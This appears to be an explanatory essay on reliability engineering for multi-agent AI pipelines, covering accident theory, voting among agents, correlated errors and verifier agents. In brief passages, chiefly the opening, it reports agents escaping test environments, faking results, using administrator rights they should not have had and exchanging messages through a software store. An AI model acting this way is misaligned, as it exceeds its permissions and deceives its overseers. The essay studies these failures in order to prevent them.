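METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not unique. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, but as with Wu's failures, estimating how often they happen would also require counting the runs that ended without harm.

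## Whether system accidents are inevitable

After their failures, OpenAI and AWS changed their designs and procedures, assuming this would prevent a repeat. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how far that assumption holds. Perrow expects some systems to have accidents no matter how hard people try to prevent them. A group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, studied hazardous organisations that seemed to avoid accidents year after year. Nancy Leveson and other engineers argue that both sides underestimate how much a designer can change.

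### Perrow's case for giving up some systems

Perrow thinks that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a combination of failures that nobody has built a safeguard against. He argues in *Normal Accidents* that the usual response, adding warnings and backups, makes the system even more complex and may create new kinds of accident.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of Perrow's examples, from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Wu's assistant had a similar problem on a much smaller scale when an audit gained the power to repair the schedule and kept adding a duplicate job. Both cases show that a safeguard can cause a failure, but not that safeguards cause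 more failures than they prevent, because the accidents they prevent seldom leave a record.

Perrow also objects only to some complex systems. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommends building complex systems from modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next and engineers can test each one separately. He would abandon systems that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody can divide up or decentralise, and he includes existing nuclear plants among them. He would presumably tolerate the online shop's pipeline, where the worst failure would lose money, and object to a tightly coupled group of agents controlling an electricity grid.

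In 1984, Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl happened two years later. Yet he denies that either Chernobyl or the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima was a normal accident. In a normal accident, he writes, everyone tries very hard to be safe, whereas Fukushima's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. This condition is hard to meet, because investigators can nearly always find somebody who could have tried harder, as Perrow did at Three Mile Island. If poor effort disqualifies an accident, it is very hard to test whether normal accidents are inevitable.

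### Central control and local judgement

Perrow's other reason for pessimism is that tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for local judgement, and one organisation can hardly have both. A pipeline with an orchestrator relies on central control. The orchestrator can halt the other agents with one instruction, but it has only the information they report. In the shop, it receives a pass with no indication that the pass was based on year-old replies. Peer-to-peer agents, which message each other directly, rely on local judgement. A coding agent that detected the date on the replies could flag the test immediately, but it might have no way to hold back a release that another agent had started.

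Peer-to-peer agents may not stay decentralised. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that a small group of agents may come to control a larger population through communication, and that errors may grow when agents keep trusting each other after seeing bad results. Agents in such a pipeline would no longer exercise independent local judgement, and there would still be no one who could see the whole pipeline.

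Software partly eases the dilemma because an orchestrator can receive every log and message almost instantly. But the orchestrator must then either read them all, which leads to more errors in He's model of layered agents, or rely on summaries that omit findings.

Practice on aircraft carriers suggests a way round part of the problem. The Navy has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that this discretion only allows a change to a state that is almost always safe. Aborting a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

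By the same reasoning, a developer could let any agent in the shop's pipeline stop a release but let none of them start one alone. Stopping a release before deployment is safe because the old checkout keeps running, but stopping it halfway through could leave new code on some servers and old code on others.

### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, asked why some organisations perform far better than theory predicts. Their Berkeley research group had studied American air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. Karlene Roberts, a member of the group, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not.

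The group attributed these records to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, constant attention to problems, and redundancy in equipment and people. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft, and an officer oversees them. Staff learn from near misses, simulations and stories about past events where trial and error would be too dangerous.

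Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts thought the carriers especially puzzling because the crews are young and mostly inexperienced, half the officers leave every year, and the ship has to rebuild its working organisation about every eighteen months. This suggests that procedures and training can make up for individual inexperience, at least if enough people remain to pass them on. That is mildly encouraging for agent pipelines, because an agent often starts a job with no memory of earlier ones.

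*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) shifted attention from the structure of high-reliability organisations to what their members do, and identified five habits. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) translates these habits into changes to a group of coding agents.

| Habit | In a human organisation | Proposed change for coding agents |
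|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Look for potential problems before they grow | Give the largest reward when the whole program runs, and little or none for single steps |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first, easy explanation | Run an operation before committing the change |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening on the front line | Have several agents examine critical code, for example in a debate |
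| Commitment to resilience | Detect, contain and recover from errors | Add an agent that only finds and corrects bugs |
| Deference to expertise | In a crisis, follow whoever knows most, whatever their rank | Let subagents disobey the head agent when a task is unsafe or they lack the tools for it |

No experiment supports these proposals yet, and some fit better than others. The last is close to the original idea and would give a pipeline some of the local discretion that Perrow thought complexity required. The first is further from it, because human staff who are preoccupied with failure worry about small anomalies even when the job succeeds, whereas a reward for the finished program gives an agent no reason to do so. That reward might even encourage shortcuts, as when OpenAI's training system rewarded an agent for using administrator rights it should not have had.

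Designers sometimes claim these habits too easily. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that combines the answers of several agents, and it counts their consensus as deference to expertise. But deferring to an expert means following the one person who understands the problem, even against everybody else, and a vote could overrule that person. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives critic agents a veto over unacceptable output, which is more like the seaman's power to abort a landing.

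Among the practices that the Berkeley group admired, redundancy is the easiest for agents to adopt, although copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Training is also possible, but the developer does most of it before the pipeline exists. Learning from near misses is harder, because the next run does not benefit unless somebody records the event and changes the agent's instructions, memory or training. Wu found that even recorded lessons did not last until an automatic scan enforced them.

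Deference to expertise depends on an agent recognising when a task is beyond it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on twelve measures. One was calibration, which means that an agent reporting 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Over 24 months of new models, reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy did. They name predictability as one of the two areas that most need research.

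Many of the habits are practiced by the people who oversee the pipeline. Staff preoccupied with failure would probably have stopped OpenAI's test in June after finding agents exchanging messages through a software store.

### Doubts about the reliable organisations

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records and then credited their habits for those records. Leveson and colleagues object that other organisations may have had the same habits and still had accidents. They add that the chosen cases were unusually favourable, because the staff knew almost everything technical about their work and the technology changed slowly. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can also postpone a landing exercise in bad weather without serious consequences.

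Agent pipelines rarely have such conditions. Developers often replace the underlying model, and nobody can fully predict its behaviour. The shop also wants its checkout changed before the payment company switches off the old interface. The habits may still help, but the carriers are weak evidence that these habits would be enough.

Dulac and colleagues also criticise the definition of a high reliability organisation. They argue that almost any dangerous organisation that is still open could claim to have avoided catastrophe tens of thousands of times, so they propose comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period. By their account, carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. Hopkins says in *Issues in safety science* that it is impossible to identify real high reliability organisations with which to test the theory.

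### Air traffic control and the removal of hazards

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but not that they make accidents inevitable. In their view, Perrow assumes that every effort to make a system safer also makes it more complex, which is true of redundancy but not of many other measures. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right socket. Some protections, such as lifeboats, are useful even if nobody predicted what would cause the accident.

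Air traffic control is their main example. The Berkeley researchers had presented it as a complex, tightly coupled system that nevertheless works. Leveson and colleagues reply that it works because its designers deliberately decoupled it:

- Each controller handles one sector or one phase of flight, and the designers restricted how controllers pass an aircraft from one to another.
- Wide spacing between aircraft leaves time to correct a controller's mistake.
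- Different kinds of aircraft and flight have their own parts of the airspace.

If they are right, the safety record supports Perrow's theory, since a loosely coupled system should have few system accidents. But decoupling can also have drawbacks. Leveson and colleagues report that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years because nobody could introduce new technology safely, and that air traffic was heading for gridlock.

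The shop could apply the same approach by deleting the saved replies. The tests would fail whenever the practice server was down, and the release would have to wait. The pipeline would have one fewer part, and the coincidence that sold $20 goods for 20 cents could not happen. An extra agent to check the age of the replies might also have prevented it, but it would have been another part that could fail.

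Perrow recommends modules because they loosen coupling, and he has described air traffic control as a system that became less tightly coupled, so the charge that he considers only redundancy is too strong. He and his critics still disagree about how often designers have that choice. Perrow believes that some dangerous systems cannot be divided into modules. Leveson and colleagues think he wrongly assumed that all nuclear plants must be like American ones, which historically followed one basic design. They treat the remaining risk as a trade-off against cost and performance, and society has to decide how much of it to accept.

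They also separate safety from reliability, which is how consistently a part meets its specification. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed even though every part had met its specification. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires failures, so it excludes accidents like this one unless the design error counts as a failure.

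In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that a good benchmark score describes a component and cannot establish that the system around it is safe. They also say that the risks behind disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that organisations had social, political or economic reasons not to act. They therefore reject the idea that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

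OpenAI's response to the June alert fits that description. But an organisation can know of so many risks that the knowledge is little help. Dulac and colleagues note that the Space Shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and over 3,000 waivers, which let it fly with potential problems unresolved.

### How little the accident record settles

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for evidence in the handling of American nuclear weapons and found a long series of near misses, as well as ways that backups can backfire. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) credits him with showing that political pressure and bureaucratic interests add to the dangers Perrow described. For example, a unit that wants to protect its budget or reputation has a reason not to publicise a near miss, and if it stays quiet, nobody else can learn from it.

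No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses could therefore reflect either good luck or effective defences. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 5 per cent every year, the chance of 60 years without one would be nearly 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰).

Comparing industries is not much more decisive. Leveson and colleagues object that aircraft and nuclear weapons, which Perrow rates as complex and tightly coupled, have few accidents, while mining, which he rates much lower, is dangerous. But his theory concerns system accidents, and a mine can kill many people through ordinary rock falls, which are not system accidents. The critics also cite chemical plants as an example of dangerous manufacturing, although Perrow groups these with nuclear plants.

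Such replies defend the theory but risk making it unfalsifiable. If a safe industry can always be reclassified as loosely coupled, and an unwelcome accident as a component failure, no record could count against the theory. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow himself admits a "possible circularity", because he may have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents.

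Hopkins argues that normal accident theory covers only a very small category of accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little to policymakers. He later wrote that it fails to explain any real accident. It plausibly explains the AWS outage, however, and the advice to loosen coupling is useful to designers even if pure system accidents are rare.

### Predictions that agents could test

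Developers can run the same agent pipeline thousands of times and break it on purpose, which was never possible with reactors or aircraft carriers. The three schools' arguments were not written about agents, but they imply different results when a developer changes a complex, tightly coupled pipeline.

| Change | Perrow | High reliability researchers | Leveson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second checker | Catches familiar faults but creates new combinations | Fewer accidents | Fewer accidents from random faults, little help with design errors |
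| Study near misses and retrain agents and staff | Accidents from unforeseen combinations continue | Accidents become steadily rarer | Some improvement, limited by the hazards still in the design |
| Remove a hazard or a connection | Fewer accidents, but some systems cannot change enough | Fewer accidents, though good habits matter more | The largest improvement, often at the lowest cost |

For the first change, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes a way to calculate whether redundant agents help. The method estimates a range for each agent's failure rate and works out what those ranges imply for the whole system. It also counts the rule that combines the agents' answers as a part that can fail.

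Researchers could test for the interactions Perrow describes by inserting faults into a pipeline one at a time and then in pairs. Suppose one fault alone causes harm in 2 per cent of runs and another in 3 per cent. If they act independently, both together should cause harm in about 5 per cent of runs, so a result of 40 per cent would reveal an interaction. A pipeline with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs. Adding five safeguards, each with one way to fail, would raise the number of pairs to 300, and Perrow's theory predicts that some of the 110 new pairs will cause harm. The test can cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so researchers would also need records from live pipelines.

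The choice of measure also matters. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's robustness to faults by dividing its accuracy when tools fail by its normal accuracy. An agent that stops and asks for help whenever a tool fails would score badly, yet it may be the safest to deploy. Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately, by how often agents break set limits and how serious the violations are. Researchers should also rate each pipeline's complexity and coupling before seeing the results, to avoid Perrow's circularity.

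Perrow and Leveson's group both expect removing connections to reduce harm, so a test between them has to measure the harm that remains. If developers can keep removing connections until harmful combinations almost disappear, and the pipeline still does its job, Leveson's group is right about that kind of pipeline. Perrow is right about it if the harm stops falling and developers can reduce it further only by removing something the job requires.

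## Duplicate agents and voting

A second checker is the easiest change for a developer to add and test, and its simplest form is another copy of an agent. Software runs the same step several times and passes on the majority answer. A spare agent needs only a few more model calls, which are much cheaper than a spare pump for a power station, so developers can use far more redundancy than the engineers Perrow described.

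### What a vote can remove

A vote removes errors that occur in only a minority of runs. Suppose the online shop has three research agents search the payment company's documentation separately. One finds the old page and reports dollars, but the other two report cents, so the orchestrator receives a correct note. The two faults that let the wrong price through therefore no longer occur together.

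Voting one step later would not have helped, because three coding agents that receive the same wrong note will all write code in dollars, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A bad specification has the same effect. If the manager's request mistakenly leaves out refunds, every coding agent may leave them out too.

A vote also can't undo an action. If three agents each charge a customer's card and then compare results, the customer has paid three times. The agents have to vote on proposed actions before any is taken, and a single tool has to carry out the winning one.

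### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. Suppose also that wrong agents always give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. A majority of three is then wrong in two situations:

- Exactly two agents are wrong: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The 3 is the number of possible pairs.
- All three are wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

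The total is 0.028, so the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for parts that can fail together. A fraction of each part's failures, β (beta), comes from causes that affect every copy at once, and the rest occur separately. If β is 30 per cent, the calculation has three steps:

1. Shared errors occur at a rate of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. All the voters are then wrong, and so is the vote.
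2. Separate errors occur at a rate of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 per agent. They mislead a majority of three at a rate of 3 × 0.07² × 0.93 + 0.07³, or about 0.014.
3. The vote as a whole is wrong at a rate of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.014, or about 0.044.

| Voters | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |

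More voters reduce only the separate errors, so no number of them can bring the rate below 3 per cent.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects either every agent or none. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother model, in which a hidden common factor raises or lowers every model's chance of being wrong on a given question. It proves that adding models still can't reduce the majority's error rate to zero. The floor depends on how strongly the common factor links the models. By the paper's formula, if each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the floor is about 1 per cent at a correlation of 0.3 and about 5 per cent at 0.6.

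### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so developers often mix models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

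Models from the same company overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder for a developer to find voters that are both accurate and independent. Some of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because every model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs, in a sample of only 46 questions, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident wrong answers, and it lists flawed questions among the possible reasons.

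Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* voters have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

*k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

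The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72 per cent of the pairs, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of such gaps.

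Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the problem also appears in more practical work. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software were worth about 1.6 independent votes. These figures are approximate, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that the ceiling on useful votes does not hold in general when some pairs of voters are more alike than others.

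The comparison below covers the three sets of questions that Kohli used and a set from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Task | Voters | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

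On the law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

A developer can identify the best model only by testing on questions with known answers. Without such a test, a vote gives some protection against choosing a poor model, since a panel of models is usually more accurate than its average member.

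### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing their written answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress better as a pair. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap in mistakes expected by chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different averaged 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers barely predicted this overlap, so a developer can't judge independence by checking whether models express different opinions.

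Diversity can also lower quality. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports that combining several answers from one strong model beat combining answers from different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the models varied in quality. Adding a weaker model helps only if its answers contribute enough new information to make up for its extra mistakes.

These studies mostly concern models answering questions, but Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested agents that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program and the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of 69 combinations,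 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Voting still helped considerably, reducing the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs, so shared faults removed most of the theoretical benefit. Ron and colleagues traced many of these faults to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, a problem that extra copies can't fix.

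### A million steps without an error

The strongest positive result comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model.

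MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these are more likely to be wrong.

If each vote is wrong with probability *e* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance that a wrong answer wins is at most about (*e* / (1 − *e*))ᵏ. With one error per thousand votes and a lead of three, that is roughly one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1 per cent. Without voting, the system would make about a thousand mistakes on average.

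The calculation assumes independent errors, which was nearly true for this puzzle. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. The full run had some shared errors, and one move needed 18 votes, but most mistakes seem to have been random slips, which another attempt usually avoids. A model with a mistaken belief about Colombian law, however, tends to repeat the error on every attempt. This difference probably explains why copies of one small model did so well here while panels of larger, more varied models did poorly on the law questions.

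The puzzle also had several features that open-ended work usually lacks:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the agents never had to plan.
- Each move had one correct answer, and software could compare answers exactly.
- The position of the disks and the previous move were all that an agent needed to know.
- The researchers knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate before deciding how large a lead to require.
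- Nothing outside the system changed until the vote was over.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and they leave planning tasks to future work. In the shop's pipeline, choosing between dollars and cents resembles a move in the puzzle because it has one right answer that agents can look up, but deciding everything the new checkout should do is much less like such a move.

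### The Six Sigma claim

*The Six Sigma Agent* makes the more ambitious claim of 3.4 errors per million steps, compared with 50,000 for a single agent, on tasks such as checking invoices, sorting customer complaints and reading contracts. Five agents attempt each small step, and the system adds up to eight more if the vote is contested. All the authors work for Lyzr, which sells agent software.

The figure of 3.4 errors per million was calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", the method used above for three independent voters. The paper gives no number of trials, and measuring such a low rate would take millions of checked steps. For 13 agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives about one error per million, while 3.4 is the target set by the Six Sigma quality standard. The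 system is also meant to accept an answer once 60 per cent of the agents agree, so three wrong agents out of five could decide a vote before any others joined. By the same formula, this could happen more than 1,000 times in a million.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. The paper's formula for correlated errors has the same form as the beta-factor model, so voting cannot reduce the error rate below the correlation multiplied by one agent's error rate. The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between different families of models. With an error rate of 5 per cent per agent, the minimum is 4,000 errors per million. With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, it would be nearly 20,000. The paper states that the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but by its formula the limit is below 0.0001, even with 13 agents.

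An error rate of 0.4 per cent would still be about 12 times lower than a single agent's. A split vote can also be a useful warning. In one of the paper's examples, the agents split three to two on the severity of a security problem, which prompted a person to review it. Agreement is less informative, because Kohli's nine models were still wrong about one time in eleven when they all agreed.

### How redundancy can backfire

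Scott Sagan, who documented near misses with American nuclear weapons, describes three ways backups can make a system less safe. They add complexity, they let people shirk responsibility by assuming someone else will catch the problem, and they encourage operators to take more risks.

MAKER gives a small example of added complexity. In early tests, the researchers used a program that repaired badly formatted answers so that they could still count as votes. Compared with discarding those answers, repairing them led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Bad formatting had been a sign of a confused model, and the repair program hid it. Something similar but more serious happened at the Fermi reactor, where a safety feature blocked the coolant. Duplicates can also exhaust shared resources. Running every step five times would use up a quota five times as fast, and an exhausted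 quota stopped the evening digest in Wu's assistant.

Vote counting can fail too. *The Six Sigma Agent* groups answers by how similar another model rates their wording and meaning. Two notes that are identical except that one says "dollars" and the other says "cents" might well end up in the same group.

There is less evidence of shirking. Voters that work separately and don't know about each other have no reason to make less effort. Agents that read each other's work could rely on it too much. The reviewer agents tested by Xie and colleagues often failed to stop a false notice, but the experiment didn't show whether they would have been more careful alone. People seem more likely than agents to shirk, although this is a guess. A manager who sees nine agents agree has less reason to open the payment company's documentation.

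The third danger is already visible in proposals. *The Six Sigma Agent* recommends cheaper models that make five times as many errors, on the grounds that voting will compensate. It also suggests that voting could make agents reliable enough for uses previously ruled out, such as medical diagnosis support and industrial process control. The paper warns against relying on the system too heavily and calls for human oversight. But if agents share more errors than the designers assume, these changes would put a less capable pipeline to more dangerous work.

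### When every copy receives the same bad update

Duplicates do not protect against a fault in something they all use, such as a new version of their model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze this problem mathematically for a fleet of agents built on the same model. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Their theorem is that a shock to the shared model sets a minimum for this loss, which remains however large the fleet becomes. They count an accidental bad update as such a shock.

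Suppose 1,000 shops each use one agent. If each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, about ten fail on a typical day and almost never more than 25. Now suppose the only danger is a shared update with a 1 per cent daily chance of breaking every agent. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Doubling the number of shops makes the share of agents that fail each day more predictable when failures are independent, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each shop from a shared update.

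The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the shock reaches every agent, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative. The theorem is more useful for comparing remedies. Dividing the fleet into separate segments can limit how far trouble spreads between agents, but only preventing the shock or ending the shared dependence lowers the floor.

If three voting agents run on the same model, a bad update would compromise all three votes. Moving one agent to another company's model would not be enough, because the other two would still form a majority. With three separately maintained models, a bad update to one would affect only one vote. Mixing models can therefore be worth doing to protect against bad updates, even where it does little to correct mistakes the models share.

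## Verifier and critic agents

Copies of an agent do the same job and tend to fail on the same hard parts of it. A verifier agent instead accepts or rejects another agent's work, and a critic agent also proposes changes. Either can stop a fault at the stage where it began, but each also adds its own faults and connections to the pipeline.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the online shop puts a verifier between its research agent and its coding agent, and the research agent's note wrongly gives amounts in dollars.

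1. The verifier receives the note. Depending on the design, it may also receive the manager's request, the pages that the research agent read, or access to the payment company's documentation.
2. It compares the note with the documentation, or only with its own idea of what such a note should contain.
3. If it accepts the note, the orchestrator passes it to the coding agent.
4. If it rejects the note, the research agent tries again, ideally with a reason to work from.
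5. If the rejections continue, the pipeline reaches a limit on attempts. It then stops, asks a person, or goes on with the latest version.

A verifier that sees only the note has little reason to reject it, because dollars are as plausible as cents. But more context does not always help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared critics that saw a task and the agent's changes with critics that also saw the full record of its work. Critics with the full record did better on one set of coding tasks, had mixed results on another, and did worse on visual tasks such as building a playable game. They were also 29 to 43 per cent more expensive on the coding tasks. Reading an agent's reasoning may make a critic more likely to accept it, but the experiment did not test this.

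Acceptance does not always show how much the verifier checked. The coding agent receives only a pass for the note, with no record of whether the verifier opened the documentation or merely judged the note to be well written.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong note will get past a verifier. Suppose the research agent never finds the right page, and the verifier has a 20 per cent chance of missing a wrong note, independently each time. The chance that a wrong note gets through is 20 per cent after one attempt, 49 per cent after three and 67 per cent after five (1 − 0.8⁵). Limiting the number of attempts therefore reduces this risk.

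If the pipeline continues anyway after reaching the limit, the verifier has found the fault but changed nothing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents that keep some information private, calls this "detection without consequence". Running out of time can have the same effect. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, the critic confirmed that a program did not finish cleaning up after a cancelled task, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent completed a repair.

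### Evidence and opinion

A test or a database lookup checks work against something outside the conversation. A model that only reads another model's text must judge it by the instructions, the text and its own training. The reviewers in the experiments by Xie and colleagues were in a similar position, and they failed to stop a false notice.

The two kinds of check can work together, with a model choosing the test and a computer running it. In one task, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in a log file, tested it, and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. In another task, an agent translated an old COBOL program into Python. The critic found a calculation with a negative result, for which the new program wrote a minus sign and the old one didn't. Both agents then fixed the problems successfully.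 Each rejection came with a failure that the agent could reproduce, so neither agent had to trust the critic's claim.

A critic may add only noise when the work it reviews cannot be run. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a group of agents that use images to test scientific hypotheses, and a critic that reviews how their code runs. When the critic also reviewed planning and interpretation, evidence accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points and verdict accuracy by 4.9. This is one comparison in one system, but it suggests that a critic's usefulness depends on what it can check.

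Outside evidence can also be wrong. If a verifier reran the shop's tests while the practice server was down, it would use the same year-old replies and get the same false pass. The verifier needs evidence that doesn't come through that server.

### When checking does more harm than good

Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, and each introduces a fault in 2 per cent of jobs, independently of the others. About 18 per cent of jobs then have at least one fault (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Suppose also that a verifier after each stage catches 80 per cent of that stage's faults, and the agent repairs every fault the verifier catches. Each stage then lets through a fault in 0.4 per cent of jobs, and about 4 per cent of jobs end with at least one (1 − 0.996¹⁰).

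A single verifier at the end that caught 80 per cent of faulty jobs would do about as well, since a fifth of 18 per cent is also about 4 per cent. Checking every stage mainly reduces the number of later stages a fault can affect. On average, 4.5 stages follow the one where a fault occurs, and the fault can affect all of them if the only check is at the end. A check after every stage stops four faults in five before they affect any later stage, which lowers the average to 0.9. This matters most when a later stage does something irreversible.

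Real verifiers also reject good work. Suppose this one rejects 5 per cent of it, and one in ten of the resulting revisions introduces a fault. The verifier then causes faults in 0.5 per cent of good work. About three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken, because there is much more good work than bad.

The verifier and the agent may also share blind spots, as different models often do. If neither can recognise 30 per cent of the faults, a verifier that catches 80 per cent of the rest catches only 56 per cent of the total.

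| Assumptions | Faults let through per stage | Jobs with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 2.0% | 18% |
| Verifier catches 80% of faults | 0.4% | 4% |
| It also spoils 0.5% of good work | 0.9% | 9% |
| It also shares blind spots for 30% of faults | 1.4% | 13% |

The verifier breaks even when it spoils as much work as it saves:

*p × d = (1 − p) × v*

Here *p* is the stage's fault rate, *d* is the share of faults the verifier catches, and *v* is the share of good work it spoils. With a fault rate of 2 per cent and a catch rate of 80 per cent, the verifier helps as long as it spoils less than about 1.6 per cent of good work. If it spoils 0.5 per cent, it helps only at stages with a fault rate above 0.6 per cent, or 0.9 per cent with the shared blind spots, and it makes more reliable stages worse.

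The threshold also depends on cost. In the third row of the table, each check prevents a net 0.011 faults. At 10 cents per check, including the extra revisions, checking pays for itself only if an escaped fault costs more than about $9.

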